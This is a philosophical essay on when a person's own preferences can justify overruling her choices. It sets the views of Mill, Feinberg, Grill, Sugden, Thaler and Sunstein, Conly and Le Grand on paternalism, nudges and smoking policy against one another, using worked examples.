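# When a person's own preferences can justify overruling her choices

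## What it means to overrule a choice by the chooser's own preferences

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or decision, against or regardless of her present will, for her own good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic, and so is a doctor who hides a diagnosis to keep a patient from despair. Defenders of such a measure can argue that it will make the person safer or happier, whatever she thinks about it. They can instead argue that she prefers the outcome the measure promotes, and that her choice doesn't reflect that preference. This second argument is a preference-based justification. It is attractive because nobody seems to be imposing foreign values on her.

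The classic example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man starts across an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that an officer, or anyone else, may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. In the same book, Mill holds that a person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him. If Mill is consistent, the justification for stopping the man must therefore come from what the man wants rather than from what is good for him.

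Kalle Grill's *Respect for what?* uses Mill's case of the man on the unsafe bridge to separate choice from preference. A choice is what a person does, believing she could have done otherwise. A preference is her comparative evaluation of two options, all things considered. The man chooses to cross, and he prefers staying dry to falling in. Mill goes by the preference and gives the choice no weight, which Grill thinks is a bit too quick. Grill adds that the man probably also prefers crossing here to taking another route, though only because he believes the bridge is sound. An officer who stops him therefore acts on one of his preferences but against both his choice and another of his preferences.

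Well-being, or how well a person's life goes, is distinct from both choice and preference. In the bridge case, well-being and the preference for staying dry favour the same action, so the case is a poor test of which one justifies it. Grill therefore imagines a hiker who always prefers trendy jackets to windproof ones. Her friends must lend her one or the other, she regards the decision as theirs, and the trendy jacket will do her no good. Grill thinks they still have some reason to lend her the trendy one. The example is slight, and a sceptic may suspect that the reason is really her pleasure in the jacket. But if Grill is right, a person's preference can give others a reason to act even when she has made no choice and will not benefit.

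In his next sentence, Mill says that if the danger is not certain, only the man can judge whether his errand is worth the risk. The officer should then warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to reflect. Certainty matters because it lets a stranger work out what the man prefers while knowing almost nothing about him. Suppose the man gains *g* by reaching the far side and loses *L* by falling, both measured on his own scale, and the bridge gives way with probability *p*. Crossing is worth it to him when (1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*. If *p* = 1, the left side is zero, so no errand could make crossing worthwhile. If *p* = 1/20, crossing is worth it whenever *g* exceeds *L*/19, and only the man knows *g*.

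### Kinds of paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin calls an act paternalistic when it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without her consent, and only because the interferer believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe uses a wider definition that covers any interference with a person's decision-making, including manipulation, and any indifference to her current values. Under the wider definition, the officer at the bridge is a paternalist.

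Whether the officer is a soft or a hard paternalist depends on how voluntary the man's choice was. Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not sufficiently voluntary, as when the officer stops a man who does not know the bridge is rotten. Hard paternalism also interferes with voluntary choices, as when he stops a man who knows about the bridge and wants to die. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted only the soft kind and preferred to reserve the word "paternalism" for the hard kind. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree, lowered by duress, factual mistakes, strong emotion, faulty reasoning and haste. The greater and more irreversible the harm, the more voluntary a choice must be to count as "voluntary enough", so the same hurried decision could be voluntary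 enough for a haircut but not for an amputation.

Commentators disagree about whether Mill's ban on paternalism allows exceptions. According to Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, the usual reading is that Mill was a moderate anti-paternalist who allowed exceptions for people unable to make informed decisions. In the earlier *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson argues that Feinberg's exception for nonvoluntary conduct severely qualifies a ban that Mill meant to be absolute.

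Paternalism can also be classified by what the interferer corrects. Means paternalism, also called weak paternalism, corrects only how a person pursues her ends, such as by forcing a driver who really prefers safety to convenience to wear a seat belt. Strong paternalism corrects the ends themselves, such as by forcing a rider who really prefers the wind in her hair to wear a helmet. In another of Dworkin's examples, a man is about to jump from a window. A means paternalist may hold him back if he thinks he will float gently to the ground, but not if he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

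The two distinctions cut across each other, so means paternalism can be hard as well as soft. A driver may know the accident figures and want above all to arrive alive, yet leave her seat belt off because it is a bother. Making her wear it serves her own ends, so it is means paternalism. But she acts knowingly and under no pressure, so it may well be hard paternalism too.

### How choice and preference come apart

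Grill observes that liberal writers have usually assumed that people know the relevant facts, have coherent preferences and act on them. If they do, it makes no difference whether one respects a person's choice or her preference. None of these assumptions is realistic, and they fail in different ways.

The problem in the bridge case is a false belief, as it is when someone walks unawares into an empty lift shaft. She acts on a preference she has, but that preference rests on an error, and better information would change both the preference and the action.

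A person with weakness of will acts against her own judgment even though she knows the relevant facts. For example, a smoker judges that, all things considered, she would do better to stop, but lights another cigarette. *Public health* (2007), a report from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body, applies this idea to tobacco taxes. Such a tax may go against what many smokers want when they buy cigarettes, but it may also serve a higher-order desire, a desire about their own desires, to be rid of the habit. For that reason, the Council doubts that the tax must be an unacceptable form of paternalism.

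Framing can make it hard to tell what a chooser prefers. A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented that affects what the chooser picks, even though she does not care about it. In Dworkin's example, patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die, though the information is the same. One can at least say which way the smoker's judgement leans, but it is unclear which answer departs from the patient's preference, and she may have had no preference until she was asked.

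Preferences also change over time. Ben-Moshe describes Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old who has broken his neck in a riding accident and will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days after the accident, with full decision-making capacity, he asks the hospital to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern argues that the trauma has distorted who he is and that the doctors should refuse.

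Ben-Moshe calls the intern's position internal paternalism, because she judges Mr. R. to be mistaken by the standard of his own evaluative judgements. Giving blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks her religion is mistaken would be external paternalism. The intern is questioning an end, which makes her a strong paternalist on the usual classification. But she defends herself as means paternalists do, by saying that she protects what the patient really values. The philosopher Sarah Conly, for instance, defends coercion only where it reflects people's actual values, "not the values we might like them to have". An appeal to a person's own preferences can therefore be used against her choice of ends as well as her choice of means.

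### The argument in premises

Spelled out, a preference-based justification runs like this:

1. She chooses x.
2. Some evaluation of hers ranks y above x.
3. That evaluation has authority over the choice.
4. The intervention secures y at acceptable cost.
5. So there is a reason to intervene.

In the bridge case, x is walking on and y is staying out of the river, and the argument is easy to accept. In most other cases someone will object to it, though seldom to premise 1.

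Premise 2 is a factual claim, and some economists doubt that anyone can establish it when people choose inconsistently. Robert Sugden and his colleagues Infante and Lecouteux have criticised the assumption that such people have coherent underlying preferences, which would emerge if their errors were removed. What a person says when she reviews her own choices is also evidence. If she sees that she has been inconsistent and does not mind, she may not have the preference that her would-be helper ascribes to her.

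Premise 3, authority, is the most disputed. Sugden holds that public policy should respect people's choices whether or not they match any preference. Feinberg reaches a similar conclusion about voluntary choices. He holds that they are the chooser's to make, and that nobody else may reject them based on a judgement about her preferences. Others accept that some preferences have authority but disagree about which ones do. Conly at times invokes what a person would want if she were fully informed and fully rational. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use a similar ideal to explain what makes a decision a mistake, and also apply the test of whether people end up better off "as judged by themselves". Grill gives authority only to preferences the person already has, with extra weight for those that fit together and can actually be satisfied. David Enoch,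 another philosopher, gives authority to the person's deep commitments.

When a person's evaluations change, someone must also say whether her earlier, present or later ones count. Feinberg gives authority to the present self. If young people voluntarily take up smoking, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it, he thinks the later regret doesn't justify stopping them now, because that would usurp the rightful role of the present self. The intern in Mr. R.'s case instead gives authority to an earlier self.

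Premise 4 is also contested. Grill thinks there is always some reason to respect a person's choice, even when her preferences favour setting it aside. Some writers would drop premises 2 and 3 altogether. Arneson argues that no principled objection to hard paternalism succeeds, and that a large enough benefit to a person can justify overriding her own judgment of what is good for her. On that view, her preferences may be evidence of what is good for her, but they don't justify the interference.

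### From a reason to a permission

Even a sound argument of this form gives only a reason to intervene, and that reason may support some ways of intervening but not others. Mill says that if something would be better for a man, that is a good reason to remonstrate, reason or plead with him, but not to compel him. Dworkin finds it very implausible that a benefit to the person could by itself settle whether others may act, because that view ignores the means they use.

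Arneson separates two claims in Feinberg's position. The first is that harm to a consenting adult is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition, so there is nothing to weigh. The second is that each person has a right to run her own life, which can rule out interference even when there is a good reason for it. Arneson thinks it would be fanatical to treat this right as absolute, because intrusions vary so much. A seat-belt law takes away very little of a person's control over her life, while a theocracy that prescribes nearly every decision takes away almost all of it.

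Grill argues, conversely, that the reason to respect a choice can be outweighed without disappearing. A vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by mistake, and a colleague sees it. The colleague has good reason to step in, but it would still be somewhat disrespectful to swap the wrap for a hummus one. Because there is still some reason to respect the choice, it matters how the colleague steps in, and saying "that's beef" is better than making the swap.

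The Nuffield Council turned this idea into an "intervention ladder" for public health. Higher rungs need stronger justification, but even doing nothing needs some. Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and Ladders*, reproduces the eight rungs, from lowest to highest: do nothing or monitor, provide information, enable choice, change the default, offer incentives, impose disincentives, restrict choice, eliminate choice. He argues that this order is not justified. Building a cycle lane (enabling choice) ranks above handing out a leaflet (providing information), although a cycle lane restricts nobody. Taxing tobacco ranks above paying people to quit, and he sees no reason why it should. Mill would have made the opposite complaint, that taxes can rank too low, since he thought a tax meant only to make alcohol harder to get differed from prohibition only in degree. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects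 to the assumption that autonomy is greatest where nobody intervenes, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which interventions can increase autonomy as well as reduce it.

These are fair criticisms of the eight rungs, but a coarser scale of informing, nudging, blocking and coercing survives them, at least for interventions that appeal to the person's own preferences, because such an appeal can be wrong about what she prefers. At the bridge, an official could put up a sign. He could reroute the path so that walkers reach a sound bridge downstream first, leaving the old one open. That would be a nudge, which changes how options are presented and predictably alters choices without removing any option or making it much more expensive or difficult. He could also lock a gate, or have anyone who climbs it arrested. To put up the sign, he needs to know only that the planks are rotten. Mill says much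 the same of labels on poison, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what the bottle contains. To lock the gate, the official needs to know what walkers want and how much risk they would accept, and if he is wrong, they cannot correct his mistake by walking past. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, defends nudges on similar grounds, because people who reject one may well have good reasons. He allows that very strong evidence might support mandates and bans.

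Nudges have drawbacks that a scale of restrictiveness does not measure. Some work without people noticing, as when a picture of a pair of eyes led people to pay more for office coffee. Others exploit the same lapses in reasoning that were used to justify helping people in the first place. But nudges do not always need to be hidden. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default kept its effect even after people learned that it had been chosen because defaults usually work.

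Force can also be brief. In Dworkin's version of the bridge example, the walker speaks only Japanese, and the officer holds him just long enough to find out whether he knows about the planks. This is a strong intervention, but it lasts only a minute or two, and the decision is then the walker's again. If he does know and sets off again, a soft paternalist has to let him go.

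## The view that a person's choice binds others even against her preferences

Suppose the Japanese-speaking walker knows about the planks and wants to stay alive far more than he wants anything on the other bank. If he sets off again, he acts against his own preferences. Feinberg would still let him go, provided the choice is voluntary enough. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the third volume of his treatise on the limits of the criminal law, Feinberg defends a right of personal sovereignty. In a passage that Arneson quotes, he writes that a man may threaten his own life by rashness, but that life "belongs to him and to no one else". For that reason alone, Feinberg argues, the man must be the one to decide what happens to it, as long as he does not directly affect the interests of others.

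Feinberg's argument rests on a person's ownership of her life much more than on her competence to run it. Mill relied partly on the claim that people know their own circumstances better than officials do, so evidence that they often misjudge those circumstances weakens his case but not Feinberg's. A country that governs itself badly keeps its right to govern itself, and by the same reasoning a person who manages her life badly keeps her right to manage it. Even if someone else knows better what she prefers, that gives him no authority over her.

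Arneson points out that Feinberg's firmest claim covers only criminal prohibitions. Feinberg accepts a tobacco tax meant partly to discourage smoking for the smoker's own good, because he thinks punishment and official condemnation differ in kind from taxation. Arneson asks why harm to oneself should be a good reason for a tax but no reason for a criminal prohibition. The question is fair, because a person's ownership of her life should apply to tax policy as well as criminal law.

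### When a choice is voluntary enough

Sovereignty protects only choices that are the chooser's own. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, notes that Feinberg lists incompetence, subtle manipulation, duress, mistakes, strong emotion and haste as making a choice less voluntary. When these defects are serious enough, Feinberg regards the choice as foreign to the chooser, one of "the genuine choices of no one at all", so that stopping it resembles protecting her from another person. Foolishness alone doesn't make a choice nonvoluntary, because sovereignty would then protect only choices that other people found sensible.

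Hardly any choice is free of all these defects, so Feinberg asks only that a choice be voluntary enough for the harm at stake. The threshold rises with the harm because he aims to prevent people from "suffering harm that they have not truly chosen to suffer". An amputation is permanent, unlike an unwanted haircut, so the surgeon should be confident that the patient accepted the loss.

On this view, a gap between a person's choice and her preferences is at most evidence that something went wrong in how she chose. A man who wants to stay dry but walks onto a rotten bridge has probably missed something, and an officer may stop him to find out. But if the officer finds nothing wrong with how the man chose, the man's preference for staying dry doesn't justify holding him any longer.

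Grill suspects that preferences matter more to Feinberg's view than Feinberg admits. Feinberg treats ignorance as a reason to suspect that a choice does not come from the person's own will, and it is hard to see what "will" means here other than her preferences. Feinberg's best answer is that ignorance affects what she has chosen. The man on Mill's bridge chose to cross a safe bridge, but the bridge was unsafe. An officer can see that without ranking his preferences.

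### Grill's case against a strict ban

In the 2010 paper, Grill analyses Feinberg's position as a claim about which reasons count. On this reading, once a choice is voluntary enough, the chooser's own good is an invalid reason for limiting her liberty, so it has no weight at all rather than being outweighed. Grill raises four objections. He assumes throughout that people are right about their own good, so that he can't be accused of imposing values on them.

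His first case is another unsafe bridge. The walker is calm, intelligent and well informed about the bridge's general condition, but she has miscalculated, and it will collapse under her. Her choice is very voluntary, so Feinberg seems bound to let her die. He can reply that a mortal danger calls for a very high threshold of voluntariness, and that no mistake is more relevant than one about whether the bridge will hold. This reply works. But if one slip in otherwise excellent reasoning makes a choice nonvoluntary whenever the result is bad enough, then "voluntary" comes close to meaning "likely to get her what she wants", and Feinberg has moved towards the preference-based view he meant to avoid.

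In Grill's second case, a woman who is not mistaken about her own good is about to perform a dangerous stunt. Her choice is perfectly voluntary, but the stunt poses a small risk to a passer-by. Suppose her liberty counts 10 against stopping her, while the passer-by's safety counts 8 in favour and her own health counts 3. The reasons for stopping her total 11, so Grill would stop her. If her health is an invalid reason, they total only 8 and the stunt goes ahead. She may agree that her health deserves a 3 and disagree with us only about the passer-by. Feinberg can answer that a person can agree that her health matters without letting others use it as a reason to stop her. Because the woman has accepted the risk to herself, the passer-by's safety would have to outweigh her liberty on its own.

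The third objection is that nearly everyone weighs young teenagers' liberty against their welfare, even though liberty matters to them too. Grill sees no reason to treat adults differently, since they differ from teenagers, and from one another, only in degree. The best reply is that sovereignty is a status, like the vote. Cleverness also comes in degrees, but nobody gives cleverer adults more votes, because that would put some adults under the rule of others.

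Grill's last objection is that a threshold produces abrupt jumps. Let *B* be the strength of the reason to save someone from suicide and *L* the strength of the reason not to interfere. If her choice falls just short of the threshold, the net case for stopping her is *B* − *L*. If it just reaches the threshold, *B* disappears and the net case is −*L*. With *B* = 100 and *L* = 20, learning one more small fact could move her choice across the threshold and change the net case from 80 to −20. The size of the jump is *B*, so it is largest when most is at stake. Raising the threshold for grave risks moves the jump without making it smaller.

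One defence is that the law has to draw lines somewhere, because a court must convict or acquit. Grill accepts practical lines of that kind, but Feinberg offers his principles to an ideal legislator. Grill suggests a better repair, a sliding scale on which the person's good counts for less as her choice becomes more voluntary. If voluntariness *v* runs from 0 to 1 and we multiply *B* by (1 − *v*), then one may stop her when (1 − *v*)*B* > *L*, which in this example means whenever *v* is below 0.8. This removes the jump, but it also removes Feinberg's absolute ban, because a large enough *B* will outweigh *L* for any choice that is less than perfectly voluntary. An anti-paternalist should probably accept that and say that more voluntary choices bind more firmly.

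### Sugden and the self that acts

Robert Sugden defends choice without relying on a threshold of voluntariness. He begins with evidence that people choose inconsistently. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden, 2005) reports that when people in experiments face exactly the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes, they choose differently about a quarter of the time. It also describes an experiment in which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played people an annoying noise and asked whether they would listen again for a sum made from the first three digits of their social security number. The researchers then asked each person for the lowest payment they would accept. People with numbers above the median demanded 60% more than the rest.

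Sugden imagines two participants, Alan, whose number begins with 204 and who asks for $3.55, and Betty, whose number begins with 835 and who asks for $5.76. Neither has made an identifiable mistake. If reason doesn't determine what an unpleasant noise is worth, there is no correct price, so a helper has no error to correct. Many economists would instead call the difference an error and look for the price each person "really" puts on the noise.

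People can also value acting on unstable preferences. On a hot day, Sugden goes into a shop for a newspaper and passes a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. He normally dislikes sweet drinks, but he is thirsty and buys one. His preference for the drink is unstable, since he would not have bought it if it had been on a lower shelf. But his wish to be free to buy such things is stable, and he still holds it on reflection. In *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, Collins (2018) quotes a similar case from Sugden's later book, in which Jane resolves at New Year to drink less, then has an extra glass of wine in a restaurant. Planners tend to see this as weakness of will, but Sugden sees it as a change of mind, because Jane has weighed the same considerations twice and struck a different balance.

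If preferences are this unstable, they cannot serve as the standard for judging policies. Sugden proposes opportunity instead, and illustrates it with a man called Joe. Today Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. Tomorrow he can sell it back for £9. His mood each day is random. When he is unhappy he is inclined to gamble and prefers the ticket to £11, but when he is happy he prefers £9 to the ticket. Today he is unhappy, so he buys the ticket. If he wakes up happy tomorrow, he will sell it back and have lost £2 for nothing.

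Somebody might want to protect Joe by banning resale, or by banning the purchase. Sugden first tries the usual method, which treats the two moods as two selves. Never buying is worth 0 to both, and buying then selling is worth −1 to both. Buying and keeping the ticket is worth 2 to unhappy Joe and −2 to happy Joe. There is an even chance that he will sell if he can, so the expected values are:

| What the rules allow | Unhappy Joe | Happy Joe |
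|---|---|---|
| Buying and resale | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Buying only | 2 | −2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Each self does best when the rules restrict the other's choices. Full freedom is not best for either self, or on any weighted average of the two. Sugden concludes that the method leaves out Joe himself, the man who acts on both days. On each day Joe did what he felt like doing, and he can admit that he is £2 poorer without disowning either act.

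The opportunity criterion makes this a formal rule. The possible outcomes are *x* (no ticket, no loss), *y* (no ticket, £2 lost) and *z* (a ticket, £11 spent). One outcome is at least as good as another if every preference Joe might have ranks it at least as high. So *x* ranks above *y*, but *z* can't be ranked against either because Joe's preference for it depends on his mood.

Menu *R* is at least as good as menu *S* if, for every outcome in *S*, *R* contains one that is at least as good. By this rule, {*y*, *z*} is better than {*z*}, because Joe might prefer *y* to *z* tomorrow. But {*x*, *y*} is no better than {*x*}, because he would never take *y* if he could have *x*.

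Finally, Sugden applies the same rule to today's choice between tomorrow's menus. Full freedom gives Joe {{*x*}, {*y*, *z*}}, a ban on resale leaves {{*x*}, {*z*}}, and a ban on buying leaves {{*x*}}. By this rule, the first is better than the second and the second is better than the third, so Joe is best off with no restrictions.

Sugden holds that the £2 loss adds nothing when Joe could have *x* instead, but adds something when it lies at the end of a path. His reason is that Joe never chooses *y* over *x* in following the path. Joe makes two choices on two days, and he might want to make each one when the time comes. Anyone who thinks Joe should judge the two days together will reject this reasoning, and with it the ranking.

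The criterion has limits even for those who accept it. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, notes that it ranks two sets of options only when one contains everything in the other and more. It can therefore count against a shop that stops selling cake, but it can't be used to judge one that replaces cake with fruit. Since the criterion implies that extra options never make Joe worse off, it also places no value on his being able to restrict his own future choices. Christian Schubert, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015), objects that someone who dismisses all self-constraint is not a convincing role model. Sugden, in a reply also called *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, concedes that some people would choose outside constraints against, say, an addictive product, and that the criterion may need amending for them. He maintains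 that such cases are exceptional, but this is a claim about what people want and needs evidence.

Sugden (2008), in *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism*, calls it "more natural and more sensible" for most people, most of the time, to identify with the self that acts than with the self that plans and reflects. Grill's more basic objection is that identifying with something is itself an act of reflection. There must be an "I" that surveys its life and declares that it is its acting selves, so Sugden presupposes the reflecting self he wanted to set aside. A reflecting self also knows that many of its choices are mistakes, so it is unclear why it would side with all of them.

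Sugden can grant the first point, since he already describes the wish for opportunity as a considered judgement. To the second, he can reply that the reflecting self merely delegates. In his reply to Schubert, he describes a person's attitude to her future preferences as one of leaving later decisions to herself at that time. A person can delegate decisions without expecting to approve of them all. Grill similarly defends respect for mistaken choices by saying that a person may identify with a choice whose content she cannot endorse. The appeal to delegation answers the charge that Sugden's view defeats itself, but it also weakens the view, because a reflecting self that can delegate decisions can also keep some for itself. The acting self then has final authority only in people who, on reflection, want it to have that authority.

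### Whether paternalism insults

Nudges are not bad by Sugden's criterion. A cafeteria manager who moves the fruit to the front leaves the menu unchanged, so her customers have as much opportunity as before. Sugden still dislikes many nudges, so he needs a different argument against them. In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, he observes that one can treat a person as a child without exercising any power over her, and he words her objection as "Don't treat me as a child". He finds this attitude even in Thaler and Sunstein's prose. In a passage on pensions that Collins reproduces, they write that "we should surely try harder to help them get it right", and Sugden remarks that almost all their readers are among "them".

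The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong have turned this complaint into a theory of what is wrong with paternalism. For Shiffrin, a paternalist substitutes his own judgement or agency for another person's, on a matter that is properly hers to control, because he regards his own as superior. For Quong, the wrong lies in a negative judgement about her ability to look after her own interests even when she has the relevant information. Someone who acts on that judgement treats an adult as if she lacked the capacity to plan and run her life, and so denies that she is an equal. On both accounts, paternalism can be wrong even if it involves no force and leaves her no worse off.

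Appealing to the person's own preferences makes interference less insulting, because the interferer is no longer telling her that she cares about the wrong things. If she merely lacks a fact, the interference may not be insulting at all. The officer at the bridge, for example, thinks only that he knows more than the walker about the planks.

A smoker, however, knows the facts about smoking. If a friend hides her cigarettes because she would prefer to quit, the friend respects her goal but doubts her ability to pursue it, and Quong objects to this doubt. On Shiffrin's account, the appeal to preferences could even make the interference worse, because people expect to be the authority on what they want, and the friend is overruling her on that subject.

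Yet merely predicting someone's preferences better than she does can't be insulting. Sugden describes planning on a Friday to spend Saturday on jobs around the house. On Saturday he sees the sunshine and drives to the coast instead, where a café owner has bought extra crab for sandwiches because she expected people to come on impulse. He has no complaint that she foresaw his wishes when he did not. But he might well have objected if she had used her forecast to order his lunch for him, however accurate it was. The insult therefore comes from using one's own estimate of a person's preferences to decide for her, even when the estimate is accurate.

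Defenders of intervention can reply that the low opinion is sometimes the person's own. If the smoker has told her friend that she can't be trusted with a packet in the house, he insults her no more than she insults herself. But then her request, and not merely her preference for quitting, has changed what he may do. Without a request, the insult still counts against intervening, though it hardly outweighs every benefit, since most people would forgive a good deal of condescension from someone who had saved their life.

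### Respect for a choice with no preference behind it

Grill rejects the idea that choices always bind, but he thinks they deserve some respect even when no preference supports them. Suppose the vegetarian from his earlier example picks the left one of two identical hummus wraps, and her colleague swaps it for the other. Her food preferences are still met, but the colleague has been disrespectful. He might mean it as a joke, but Grill points out that it would be a joke only because of the disrespect. Similarly, Grill argues that if a buyer is indifferent between two houses with different advantages and chooses one, interfering with her purchase would be disrespectful even if it made her better off.

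Grill thinks that more than a preference against interference counts here, because the swap would still be somewhat disrespectful if she didn't mind it. He thinks people are in part their acting selves, and that they accept this even when they are blameless. For example, someone who breaks a vase she could not have seen should still help pick up the pieces.

A better objection is that the colleague takes something out of her hands, which would be rude even if a waiter had given her the wrap. To meet this objection, suppose instead that she asks for the left-hand wrap and the colleague fetching it deliberately brings the right-hand one. She has lost nothing that was hers, but the swap still seems a little disrespectful.

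If so, Feinberg goes too far in calling nonvoluntary choices the choices of no one. He can drop that phrase and keep his threshold, as long as it marks only where the right against interference begins. Below the threshold, respect for the choice can still affect how others should intervene. For instance, they may have to speak to her before they physically stop her. Sugden can welcome the example, since he never thought that a choice had to be based on a preference. But a reason to respect a choice is weaker than a duty to let it stand. That reason is decisive when both wraps are hummus, but her preference for vegetarian food easily outweighs it when one of them is beef.

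## The view that informed and error-free preferences may overrule a choice

The vegetarian with the beef wrap would put it down as soon as she learned what was in it. Many defenders of intervention generalise from cases like hers. They hold that others may set a choice aside if the chooser would have decided differently had she known the facts and been thinking clearly. On this view, authority belongs to an idealised preference, which she would have under better conditions even if she doesn't have it now.

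The best-known version of this view comes from Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008). They want nudges to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Immediately afterwards, they promise to show that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), Sugden says the obvious interpretation is that people's own judgements are the ones their error-free decisions would reveal. But nobody has unlimited cognitive abilities, so somebody else has to work out what people would decide if they had them.

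Ruth, a hypothetical smoker, is forty and smokes a packet a day. She knows that smoking causes cancer but greatly underestimates her own risk. She lights many of her cigarettes without noticing. She tells herself that one more can't matter, which is roughly true, but the seven thousand she smokes in a year do matter. She gave up at New Year and lasted three weeks. She also loves the cigarette she has after dinner.

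With full attention, Ruth wouldn't smoke the cigarettes she now smokes without noticing, and complete information would correct her estimate of the risk. Unlimited cognitive ability would let her see what the cigarettes add up to. With complete self-control she would have kept her resolution to quit, or perhaps never have made it, since she could then smoke one cigarette after dinner and no others, and might well prefer that to quitting. The real Ruth can't stop at one, so her perfect counterpart's choice is a poor guide to what would help her.

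### From nudges to bans

Sunstein (2016) extends this reasoning beyond nudges in *As Judged by Themselves*. He calls the test reasonable for all exercises of official power, including mandates, when third parties are not at risk.

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) goes much further. If a man were about to drink antifreeze that he took for a sports drink, and he didn't believe her warning, she would pull his arm away. She thinks many ordinary choices are essentially like his, because people want to be healthy and solvent but reason badly about how to get there. Telling them the facts often doesn't help, because they can know about a danger without vividly appreciating it. Nudges leave the bad option available, so some people go on choosing it. Conly would therefore ban cigarettes and make restaurants serve smaller portions.

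Conly measures welfare by how far a person fulfils her own ends, and she rejects perfectionism, the view that governments should promote lives of objective value whatever people want. She would like everyone to have to read George Eliot for an hour, but admits that this would only reflect her own taste. Officials have biases too, and less reason than Ruth to care how her life goes. Conly answers that they are also less tempted, just as someone writing a shopping list at home is not swayed by the smell of a bakery.

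Conly thinks a coercive measure is justified only if it targets something that conflicts with people's own long-term ends and succeeds in stopping it. Its benefits must also outweigh its drawbacks, including the unpleasantness of coercion, and there must be no more efficient alternative. New York's ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants easily meets these conditions. The share of restaurants using them fell from 50% to less than 2%, and diners gave up nothing they wanted, since nobody has a taste for trans fats as such.

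Cigarettes are a harder case, because smokers enjoy them. Conly replies that most of the enjoyment is relief from a craving that smoking created, and that nobody would ask a heavy person to stand on her foot just to enjoy the relief when he gets off. This is a good argument for keeping a teenager from starting, but a weaker one for stopping Ruth, who already has the craving. Conly also concedes that a ban might leave some existing smokers worse off, because it is too late to save their health.

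Conly's case for a ban also assumed that milder measures had achieved about all they could. About 20% of American adults smoked when she wrote, and she thought that a fall to 10% was "not even on the horizon". By 2022, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the figure was under 12%, without a ban. Conly did say that even 10% would be too high, but the fall makes it harder to argue that only coercion can reduce smoking enough.

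The economist Julian Le Grand and his co-author Bill New reason similarly but favour gentler measures. In *Government Paternalism* (2015), they look for "reasoning failure", an inability to achieve the ends that people set themselves. In *Future Imperfect* (2018), Le Grand lists its four sources as limited technical ability, limited experience or imagination, limited willpower and limited objectivity. Because a smoker's autonomy may be one of her ends, he leans towards a tax or a smoking licence rather than prohibition.

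Le Grand considers an eighteen-year-old who wants to buy cigarettes. Suppose smoking gives her a benefit *b* now and carries a probability *p* of an illness that would do her harm *H* later. She gives later harms a weight *d*, where *d* = 1 means that they matter to her as much as present ones. By her own standards, smoking is worth it if *b* > *dpH*. If she has *p* wrong, Le Grand says, officials should tell her the true risk and leave the decision to her. If they merely dislike her *d*, they have no grounds for complaint, since how much she cares about the future is a matter of her preferences. But at eighteen she can hardly imagine being sixty-five and ill, so she is likely to misjudge *H*, and he thinks officials may intervene in that case.

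The value of *d*, however, still affects the answer. Suppose that *b* = 10, *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 1. If she imagines that the illness would cost her 20, the expected cost is 6 and she smokes. If it would really cost her 100, the expected cost is 30 and she has made a mistake. But if *d* = 0.3, that expected cost of 30 is discounted to 9, and smoking is still worth it to her. An official who accepts what Le Grand says about *d* must therefore find out her *d* before he can call her choice a mistake.

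Critics accuse paternalists of favouring the preferences of an imaginary rational self. Le Grand replies that he doesn't need to imagine one, since officials can observe how people with smoking-related diseases fare, and might conclude that the pleasure of smoking outweighs the harm. He does assume that most people mainly aim to maximise their utility over a lifetime, and someone who cares much more about her twenties than her seventies may not share that aim. He also offers a defence in which the government bargains with a young woman on behalf of her older self. It might borrow money to pay her not to smoke, then recover it from her in tax decades later. Le Grand doesn't count this as paternalism, because it treats the two selves as separate parties to a deal.

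Conly faces the same difficulty about weights. Sugden doubts that preferences are stable, and she replies that ends, at least, are fairly stable. Wording or layout may change which pension plan people pick, but they never come to think that cancer is fine. That is true, but Ruth is choosing between a pleasure and a risk, not between cancer and health, and two people who want both pleasure and health can weigh them differently. Conly allows for this when she says that people reasonably ski although they might hit a tree. Le Grand holds that evidence can show that a means fails but cannot refute an end. How much risk a pleasure is worth looks more like an end than a means, yet a ban applies one answer to everybody.

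### The theories behind the test

Economists and philosophers developed versions of the ideal long before *Nudge*, mainly to define what is good for a person rather than to justify interference. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those he would have if he had all the relevant factual information, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi more briefly defined informed preferences as those a person would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. By this definition, a man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong drug has an informed preference for the right one.

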